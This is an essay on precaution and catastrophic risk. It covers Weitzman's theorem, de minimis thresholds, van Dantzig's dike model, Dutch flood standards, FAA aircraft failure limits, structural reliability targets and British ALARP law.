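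Later evidence has made the highest figures look less likely. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave 2°C to 5°C as the very likely range of warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide, not counting the warming that releases of this kind would add. This weakens Weitzman's example more than his theorem, which depends on how fast the probabilities fall in the extreme tail.

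Nordhaus (2010) replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the structure of uncertainty and on risk aversion. In the fat-tailed example, the contributions would stop at 0.35 if no disaster could reduce consumption below 1/100 of today's level. The total would also be finite if the value of extra consumption stopped rising below some level of poverty. Without such a limit, people would give up nearly everything to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of having nothing, and nobody behaves like that.

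Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to their particular form. Nordhaus's reply is convincing against an infinite answer, but the basic idea still holds, because a finite answer can also depend mostly on outcomes that an analyst knows almost nothing about. Minimizing expected cost therefore does not always avoid the arguments about remote catastrophes that trouble users of the worst-case rule.

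### Ignoring small probabilities

One proposal is to ignore any danger whose probability is below a threshold, however terrible it would be. Philosophers call this a *de minimis* requirement, after the legal maxim that courts do not concern themselves with trifles. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, thinks any plausible precautionary principle needs one. Above the threshold, the greater the possible catastrophe, the weaker the evidence needed to justify precaution. Hopster dismisses the fear that 5G networks damage health, for example, because it has no credible scientific basis.

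The threshold of evidence for applying the precautionary principle is hard to set. Turner and Hartzell point out that if the slightest indication of harm is enough, the principle applies to every risky activity. If regulators demand much more evidence, it no longer applies to the scientifically uncertain cases it was meant for.

A fixed threshold also has the same problem with cases near the line as Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic. Suppose the plant operator ignores chances below 1 in 100,000, and a pump failure would cost 10 billion. If the chance of failure is 1 in 110,000, her expected loss is about 91,000, but she refuses to spend 10 on a backup. Hopster replies that the line may be vague and disputed and still have clear cases on either side. That is true of many useful distinctions, but it does not help a regulator whose case is near the line.

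Dividing a risk can bring it below the threshold without reducing the total. A factory with a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of a disastrous leak is above a threshold of 1 in 10,000. If its owner splits production among 20 sites, each with an independent 1 in 20,000 annual chance of an equally disastrous leak, every site is below the threshold, but the chance of at least one disaster is still almost exactly 1 in 1,000. Measuring the risk over shorter periods has the same effect, since an annual chance of 1 in 1,000 is only about 1 in 365,000 per day.

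To prevent this, the regulator could apply the threshold to the total risk, but she would then have to decide which sites and how many years to add together. If she includes enough of them, almost any repeated risk exceeds the threshold, and if she includes too few, the owner can divide the risk again. Using expected cost avoids this problem because 20 expected losses add up to the same total however the owner divides them.

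It may also be unclear whether a probability is below the threshold, because the estimate may be wrong. J. Adam Carter and Martin Peterson considered how to combine a model's probability with the probability that the model is sound. Multiplying the two, which seems natural, makes a danger look smaller when the model is less reliable. Carter and Peterson find that unacceptable because an unreliable model seems to be a reason for more caution.

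Hopster defends multiplication for a fixed outcome that is already the worst realistic case. Suppose scientists conclude, after allowing for errors in their models, that the North Sea will rise by at most one to two meters this century. Weaker evidence for this worst case should then make it less likely to pass the threshold. If the outcome can vary, however, weaker evidence may mean that the sea could rise further than expected.

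Multiplying a model's estimate by the chance that the model is right still assumes that there is no danger if the model is wrong. Suppose a model puts the chance of an accident at 1 in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is flawed and the true figure is 1 in 1,000. Multiplying 1 in a million by 99% gives slightly less than 1 in a million. Counting both possibilities gives about 11 in a million, mostly from the chance that the model is flawed. Hopster acknowledges that the probability of a flawed analysis may be far larger than the probability it reports. For a rare disaster, a reported figure below the threshold is therefore weak evidence that the true risk is below it.

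### Which scenarios to include

The worst-case rule depends heavily on which outcomes the analyst lists, so adding one remote scenario can reverse the choice. Suppose that without a backup, a failure of the operator's main pump would cost 100,000. She then learns that the backup's fuel could catch fire and destroy the whole plant, which would cost 200,000. An engineer adds that a main pump failure without a backup could flood a nearby town, which would cost 500,000.

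| Scenarios included | Worst cost with the backup | Worst cost without it | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pump failure | 10 | 100,000 | buy |
| Also a fuel fire | 200,010 | 100,000 | do without |
| Also a flooded town | 200,010 | 500,000 | buy |

The choice changes twice, even if the fire and the flood each have only a 1 in a billion chance of happening. At those odds, the fire adds 0.0002 to the expected cost of buying the backup, and the flood adds 0.0005 to the expected cost of not buying it. Someone who wants a particular decision can therefore often get it by adding one more disaster to the analysis.

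Other defenders of precaution agree with Gardiner that only plausible scenarios should count, and some have proposed tests. In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, Boyer-Kassem quotes a version that requires a "scientifically plausible mechanism" leading from the activity to a catastrophe. Turner and Hartzell discuss a stricter test, which requires some preliminary evidence that the activity will cause the harm and some reason to think the harm would be serious.

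The first test excludes dangers that nobody can explain, but it allows both of the operator's new scenarios, since fuel burns and water can flood a town. The stricter test might exclude both scenarios, depending on what counts as preliminary evidence. It could also exclude a real danger from a new technology that nobody has had time to study. Turner and Hartzell note that intuitions about harm have often been wrong, as when people believed that forest fires always damaged the environment.

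The operator's decision depends less on which scenarios she lists if she gives each one a highest plausible probability. Suppose she is confident that the chance of an ordinary failure is at most 1 in 1,000, and that fire and flood each have a chance of at most 1 in a million. If she applies the worst-case rule to expected costs, as Wald intended, the worst case is 10.2 with the backup and 100.5 without it, so she buys the backup, as she would have before adding the two new scenarios. The fire would change her decision only if she thought its chance could be above about 1 in 2,200.

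This approach still requires her to judge how likely a disaster could be with little evidence, and it cannot help with a scenario nobody has thought of. An analyst who minimizes expected cost has the same difficulty. Hopster argues that cost-benefit analysts tend to leave out the most catastrophic outcomes because these outcomes involve too many unknowns to quantify. Leaving out an outcome in effect gives it a probability of zero, which is usually harder to defend than a rough upper limit.

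## Safety standards that tie protection to consequences

Regulators of dikes, aircraft, buildings and dangerous workplaces require more protection where a failure would do more harm. Much of this extra protection follows from minimizing expected cost. Some requirements go further, either by limiting the risk to each person or by ignoring how unlikely a failure is.

### The height of a dike

In February 1953 the sea broke through Dutch dikes in 67 places and killed more than 1,800 people. The government appointed a Delta Commission to prevent another such disaster, and mathematicians in Amsterdam calculated for the commission how high the dikes should be. Engineers had traditionally built dikes to withstand the highest flood on record. In *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, van Dantzig (1956) instead looked for the height that would minimize the cost of building plus the expected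 cost of future floods.

Tide records from Hook of Holland showed that the chance of the sea passing a given level in any year falls exponentially as the level rises. If p₀ is the yearly chance of a flood with the existing dikes, raising them by h meters reduces it to

p = p₀e^(−αh)

where α measures how quickly extra height reduces the risk. Suppose each meter costs k and a flood costs S. The expected loss is pS a year, and with a discount rate of δ, all future losses together are worth pS/δ today. The total to minimize is therefore

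kh + pS/δ

A little extra height costs k per meter and reduces the expected losses by αpS/δ per meter. The best height is the one at which these are equal, which gives

p = kδ/(αS)

Van Dantzig used cautious estimates of 42 million guilders for k, 10 billion guilders for S and 2.6 per meter for α. He set δ, the interest rate minus the growth rate of wealth, at 2%. With these figures, the optimal yearly probability of a flood is about 1 in 31,000.

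If a flood would cost ten times as much, the best annual flood probability is a tenth as high, or 1 in 310,000. The Dutch could achieve this by raising the dikes another 89 centimeters for about 37 million guilders, less than 0.04% of the larger loss. The lower probability exactly offsets the larger loss, so the expected loss stays at about 323,000 guilders a year. In this model, protection costs so little relative to the loss that a planner may want extreme protection even without giving disasters extra weight.

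In the full calculation, van Dantzig also allowed for the dikes sinking relative to the sea and doubled the value of the property to account for deaths and disruption. Several constants were poorly known, so for each he used the realistic value that required the highest dike. These values gave a height of 6.73 meters above the standard level. He thought that combination too pessimistic and judged about 6.00 meters to be safe enough.

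He described this as a minimax problem. It resembles Wald's version of the rule, except that he assumed the lowest plausible building cost, even though the total cost is greatest when building is expensive. He found the highest dike that realistic figures could justify.

Doubling the loss adds only about 27 centimeters to the dike. Van Dantzig's figures imply that doubling the loss from the 1953 flood would have valued each death at about 1 million guilders, although he gives 100,000. He thought the authorities should choose the multiplier because no calculation could settle it. He also doubted whether expected loss was the right measure when a society faces so few comparable risks, and kept it mainly for simplicity. Risk spreading resolves that doubt for the cost of rebuilding, but not for the deaths.

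The Commission recommended less protection than the calculated optimum. According to PBL, the Dutch government's environmental assessment agency, the best yearly probability for Central Holland was below 8 in a million, or 1 in 125,000, but the Commission chose 1 in 10,000. It cited the large uncertainties in the analysis, expected the dikes to have strength to spare, and thought that a flood would not cause the maximum damage. The last two reasons correct the model's assumption that everything is lost as soon as the water passes the critical level. But the Commission also used uncertainty as a reason for a standard at least twelve times less strict, whereas under the argument's fourth premise uncertainty is a reason for caution.

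Eijgenraam later called van Dantzig's solution "incomplete and wrong" in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*. That solution returns to the same flood probability each time the authorities raise the dikes, although the property behind them has grown in value. Eijgenraam's *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* found that, under some conditions, the expected yearly loss should stay within a constant range instead. If wealth grows by 2% a year, a flood costs about seven times as much after a century, so its probability should fall to about a seventh of its original level.

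### A limit on each resident's risk

Dutch law used to limit the yearly probability of flooding separately for each area. The limits ranged from 1 in 1,250 along the upper Rhine and Meuse to 1 in 10,000 for the most important areas, according to *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding*. The standards adopted in 2017 instead start from each resident's risk of dying in a flood. The Delta Programme's *Delta Decision* says that this risk should be no more than 1 in 100,000 a year for anyone behind a dike by 2050 at the latest. The standards are stricter where a flood could kill many people or cause great economic damage.

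*Derivation of new safety standards in the Netherlands* describes how analysts set the standard for a stretch of dike. They considered the risk to each person, the chance of many deaths at once, and the economic optimum, and used the strictest of the three. The economic part is still close to van Dantzig's original model. *Risk-Aware Updating of Reliability Standards for Flood Defences* adapted that model to allow for climate change and sinking land, and the results agreed well with the economic optima behind the 2017 standards for 73 stretches of dike.

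The individual limit matters most where there is little property to protect. Suppose 100 people live on low-lying land with property worth 10 million guilders, behind a dike that costs as much to raise as the one in van Dantzig's example. His formula allows a flood about once in 31 years. If each flood kills 1% of the residents, each resident's chance of dying in a flood is about 1 in 3,100 a year, 32 times the limit.

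To meet the limit, the authorities have to reduce the chance of a flood to 1 in 1,000 a year by raising the dike another 1.3 meters, at a cost of about 56 million guilders. The extra height prevents damage worth about 16 million, so the other 40 million pays for about three fewer deaths a century. Many cost-benefit analysts would object that the money could save more people elsewhere. The case for spending it here is that residents should have a basic level of protection however few neighbors they have. The Delta Programme's *What are the consequences of the new policy relating to flood risk* justifies the change this way, noting that the earlier policy did not give everyone the same minimum. This argument is based on fairness and would be just as strong if everyone knew the probabilities exactly.

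A limit on each person's risk does not limit the total number of deaths. In an example from TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a fault in a car gives each owner a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying per year. With 1,000 cars on the road, the fault kills one person a century. With 10 million, it kills 100 people a year, although no owner's risk has changed. The Dutch therefore consider large numbers of deaths separately, and the new standards should make a flood that kills more than 100 people 15 to 20 times less likely. Officials also considered things the calculation left out, such as Schiphol airport and the northern gas fields.

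### How often an aircraft system may fail

Makers of large passenger aircraft must show that the worse the effects of a failure, the less likely it is. The current American rule, set out in the Federal Aviation Administration's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), took effect in September 2024 and is close to the European one. The agency's accompanying guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), assigns numbers to each class of failure.

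| Class of failure | Typical effects | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | physical distress, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | two or more deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 1 in 1 billion |

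Each step up in severity reduces the permitted probability by a factor of 100. Van Dantzig's formula would give the same pattern if failures in each class did about 100 times as much harm as those in the class before. That is plausible when comparing a hazardous failure that kills one passenger with a catastrophic one that destroys an airliner carrying 100 people. But the same limit covers every catastrophic failure, whether it kills two people or 500, so within this class the rule works like a chance constraint.

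The figure of 1 in a billion came from accident rates rather than from weighing costs against lives. In the 1960s, British regulators preparing to approve Concorde estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused about 10% of them. They concluded that systems should cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million flight hours. Because checking every hazard together was impractical, they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of that limit, or 1 in a billion per flight hour.

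Dividing a total in this way prevents a manufacturer from hiding a large risk by splitting it into small ones, provided that there are no more than 100. The total risk can still be substantial. If a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies 90 million hours in all, a type of catastrophic failure that just meets the limit has about a 9% chance of ever happening, which fits the FAA's description of a failure it does not expect to occur. If 100 types of failure just met the limit, the fleet would suffer about nine accidents. The FAA says that the numbers are not accident-rate goals and that it has kept them because aircraft designed under this system have proved acceptably safe.

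### Why one failure must not be enough

The rule also requires that no single failure be catastrophic. Under the FAA's guidance, designers must assume that any single part will fail during a flight, "regardless of its probability". This is the worst-case rule with a budget of uncertainty of one, meaning that the aircraft must survive the loss of any one part. Designers may use probabilities only for combinations of failures.

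Suppose a manufacturer claims that its valve fails once in 10 billion hours. A rival uses two independent valves that each fail once in 100,000 hours, so the chance that both fail in the same hour is also 1 in 10 billion. If losing the valve's function would be catastrophic, only the rival's design complies, although the calculated risks are equal.

The two claims need different amounts of evidence. To be 95% confident that a valve fails less than once in 100,000 hours, engineers need about 300,000 hours of operation without a failure. The claim about the single valve would need about 30 billion failure-free hours. The requirement replaces this probability, which nobody can test, with two that engineers can test. It answers the fourth premise well because it doesn't depend on whether the manufacturer's estimate is too high or too low.

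The calculated failure rate is correct only if the valves fail independently. If contaminated fluid disables both once in 10 million hours, the pair fails a thousand times as often as calculated. The FAA therefore treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show they are independent.

The FAA still considers probability in some cases. It may accept a single failure if the failure leads to disaster only in extremely rare conditions, or if it is too physically implausible. The rule also leaves burst engine rotors to other regulations. The use of evacuation equipment depends on circumstances too varied for anyone to calculate probabilities, so the FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests instead.

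The 2024 rule also closes a gap involving *latent* failures, which nobody notices when they happen. This gap had contributed to accidents. Suppose a backup has a 1 in 10 chance of being broken unnoticed, and the main system fails once in 100 million hours. Together they meet the limit of 1 in a billion, but on one flight in ten a single further failure would destroy the aircraft. The rule now sets three requirements for cases where two failures would be catastrophic and one could stay latent for more than one flight. The chance that the latent failure is present must be no more than 1 in 1,000, the chance of the further failure must be no more than about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour, and the manufacturer must show that adding more protection is impractical.

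The numerical method has well-known weaknesses. The FAA says that nobody can yet put useful probabilities on errors by crews or mechanics, and that a calculated figure below 1 in a billion is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. The new guidance responds to a US National Transportation Safety Board recommendation that manufacturers justify the assumptions and data behind their safety assessments of new technology, and include a suitable degree of conservatism.

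### Buildings and the price of safety

Structural engineers state safety targets as a *reliability index*, β, which is the average margin between a structure's strength and its load, divided by the margin's standard deviation. If the margin follows a bell curve, a β of 4.2 means the structure has about a 1 in 75,000 chance of failing, which is usually rounded to 1 in 100,000.

The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an international group of engineers, recommends targets that depend on both the consequences of failure and the cost of preventing it. The table gives the yearly failure probabilities in JCSS's *Target Reliability*, with β in brackets.

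| Relative cost of extra safety | Minor consequences | Moderate consequences | Large consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1 in 1,000 (3.1) | 1 in 2,000 (3.3) | 1 in 10,000 (3.7) |
| Normal | 1 in 10,000 (3.7) | 1 in 100,000 (4.2) | 1 in 200,000 (4.4) |
| Small | 1 in 100,000 (4.2) | 1 in 200,000 (4.4) | 1 in 1 million (4.7) |

Consequences are minor if a failure costs less than the structure did to build, as with a farm building. They are moderate if it costs one to four times as much, as with offices and apartments, and large if it costs four to nine times as much, as with hospitals and major bridges. The loss at the midpoint of the highest class is about 13 times the loss at the midpoint of the lowest, while the target probability is 10 or 20 times lower, depending on the row. This is about what van Dantzig's formula would recommend, so the table shows little sign of extra weight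 for the worst failures. JCSS says it derived the values from cost-benefit analysis.

For losses above the highest class, JCSS recommends a full cost-benefit analysis and adds that the right conclusion may be not to build the structure.

JCSS recommends a lower reliability target when loads or strengths vary a great deal, as they do in earthquakes, because high reliability then costs too much. In van Dantzig's model, greater variation means a smaller α, since each extra meter of dike removes less of the risk. If he had halved α and started from a 1 in 260 yearly chance of a flood, the best increase in height would have been 3.1 meters instead of 1.8, but the flood probability at the best height would still have doubled. This reasoning applies to variation that engineers can measure, but it does not settle what to do when they don't know the probabilities.

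Existing buildings have lower safety targets than new ones because strengthening them costs more than adding strength to a new design. Parts that would collapse without warning need higher targets because people would have no time to escape.

The Eurocode, the European standard for structural design, uses three reliability classes.

| Class | Examples | β for one year | Approximate yearly probability | β for 50 years |
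|---|---|---|---|---|
| RC1 | farm buildings | 4.2 | 1 in 100,000 | 3.3 |
| RC2 | homes and offices | 4.7 | 1 in 1 million | 3.8 |
| RC3 | bridges and public buildings | 5.2 | 1 in 10 million | 4.3 |

These classes depend on consequences but not on the cost of safety. For an office where extra safety has a normal cost, the Eurocode target is ten times stricter than the JCSS one. If the JCSS calculation is right, the extra protection costs more than the loss it prevents. But the comparison is rough, because the calculated probability of failure depends heavily on the engineers' models.

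These probabilities are also a poor guide to how often buildings actually collapse. The JCSS targets apply to a structure as designed and exclude human error, but failures come mainly from natural disasters and human error, according to *Current Safety Acceptance Criteria in Codes and Standards* (2008). Beyond some point, checking the drawings or supervising the builders may improve safety more than thickening the beams. The National Academies' *Risk-Informed Approaches to Safety Regulation* criticizes structural codes more broadly for including consequences only indirectly, if at all, and for setting targets for the worst events somewhat arbitrarily. Course material from JCSS's *Target Reliability* (2025) acknowledges that its classes are coarse and that engineers find it hard to assign structures to them.

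JCSS calls the best level of reliability controversial when many lives are at stake, and suggests comparing the cost per life saved with that of similar systems. Some engineers would instead set the target reliability by cost and add a separate limit on the risk to people, much as the Dutch do for dikes.

### Gross disproportion in British law

British employers must reduce risks to their workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Since *Edwards v National Coal Board* in 1949, courts have held that an employer may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is *grossly disproportionate* to the reduction in risk. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020), a guide for pipeline operators, quotes the judgment's principle that cost should count for less as the risk grows. (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable".) In UKOPA's *Cost Benefit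 Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of the regulator's views, a measure is not worth taking if

cost / benefit > disproportion factor

The disproportion factor is how many times greater than its benefit a safety measure's cost can be before the measure is no longer required. Minimizing expected cost would set the factor at 1. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) reports rules of thumb from its submission to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station: a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. HSE has no formula for choosing the factor and expects its inspectors to judge each case.

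Suppose the pump endangers people nearby and its failure would do harm valued at 100,000. If the chance of failure is 1 in 100,000, the backup costs 10 and prevents an expected loss of 1, so the operator has to buy it only under the highest suggested factor. If the chance is 1 in a billion, the backup costs 100,000 times its expected benefit, far more than any suggested factor would require her to spend. The duty gives harm extra weight but still considers its probability, as the risk-averse operator did when she multiplied her losses by twenty.

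The factor makes required spending on protection rise faster than the possible harm. If the harm grows tenfold and the regulator also raises the factor from 2 to 10, the most an employer has to spend grows fiftyfold. Expected cost would justify only a tenfold increase, so the regulator needs another reason for the rest.

Safety rules can require a company to spend more on a measure than its expected benefit is worth, partly because the company pays for safety while other people bear the danger. Without this requirement, the company might undervalue their lives. Under *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, inspectors also disregard whether a company can afford a measure, so a small firm owes its workers as much protection as a large one.

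Uncertain estimates are a weaker reason to make companies spend more than the estimated benefit. HSE already wants companies to use suitably cautious assumptions and to test how much the result depends on them. If an analyst triples the estimated risk to be safe and then applies a factor of 10, the company may have to pay 30 times the best estimate of the benefit. Money spent at that rate would usually prevent more harm elsewhere, though a regulator can answer that the company would not otherwise have spent it on safety.

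In practice, the calculation seldom decides the outcome. Inspectors start from established good practice, and HSE does not let a company rely on cost-benefit analysis alone or use it to undermine existing standards. ONR treats gross disproportion as mainly a matter of reasoned judgment. A company has to say what more it could do and why it should not do it. This allows for details that a calculation would leave out, but it also makes the duty hard to predict. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for HSE's major-hazards division, says that the disproportion must always be gross but does not define "gross".

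Critics in the nuclear industry say that this vagueness encourages excessive caution. The interim report of the government-appointed Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) found that the way people interpret the duty discourages debate and adds cost and delay. The taskforce's final report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), described an "overly conservative, process-driven culture" and recommended that the government set a national standard for tolerable risk. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, argues that one of the taskforce's recommendations on the test could affect safety law well beyond nuclear power. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation* reports that the government is taking forward all the recommendations and expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027. A clearer limit would improve decisions if the extra costs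 arise because engineers add protection when they cannot tell what the regulator will accept, but it would help less if the costs come mainly from slow procedures.

### Where the standards go beyond expected cost

| Standard | Role of expected cost | What the standard adds | Main reason for the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch dikes | sets the economic target | a limit on each resident's risk, and attention to mass deaths | a fair minimum for everyone |
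| Large aircraft | matches the steps between classes only roughly | fixed probabilities and the ban on catastrophic single failures | nobody can test very small probabilities |
| Buildings under JCSS | sets the targets, even for extreme losses | a check on the cost per life saved | disagreement over the value of a life |
| British workplaces | gives the starting point | a factor of up to 10, and good practice as a minimum | the people at risk are not the ones who pay |

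The Dutch limit on individual risk often has its greatest effect where the total stakes are lowest, because expected cost alone would justify strong dikes for a crowded city but not for a few farms. The limit is conservative in that it requires more spending than the expected loss warrants, but the size of the possible disaster is not the reason for it.

Only the ban on catastrophic single failures is designed to apply regardless of probability. Designers can usually obey it because they can list an aircraft's parts and install a second valve at modest cost. Dike builders could not obey a similar rule for floods. A committee that the Dutch government appointed in 1940 concluded that flood heights have no practical upper limit, so every dike leaves some chance of disaster and the law has to set the acceptable level.
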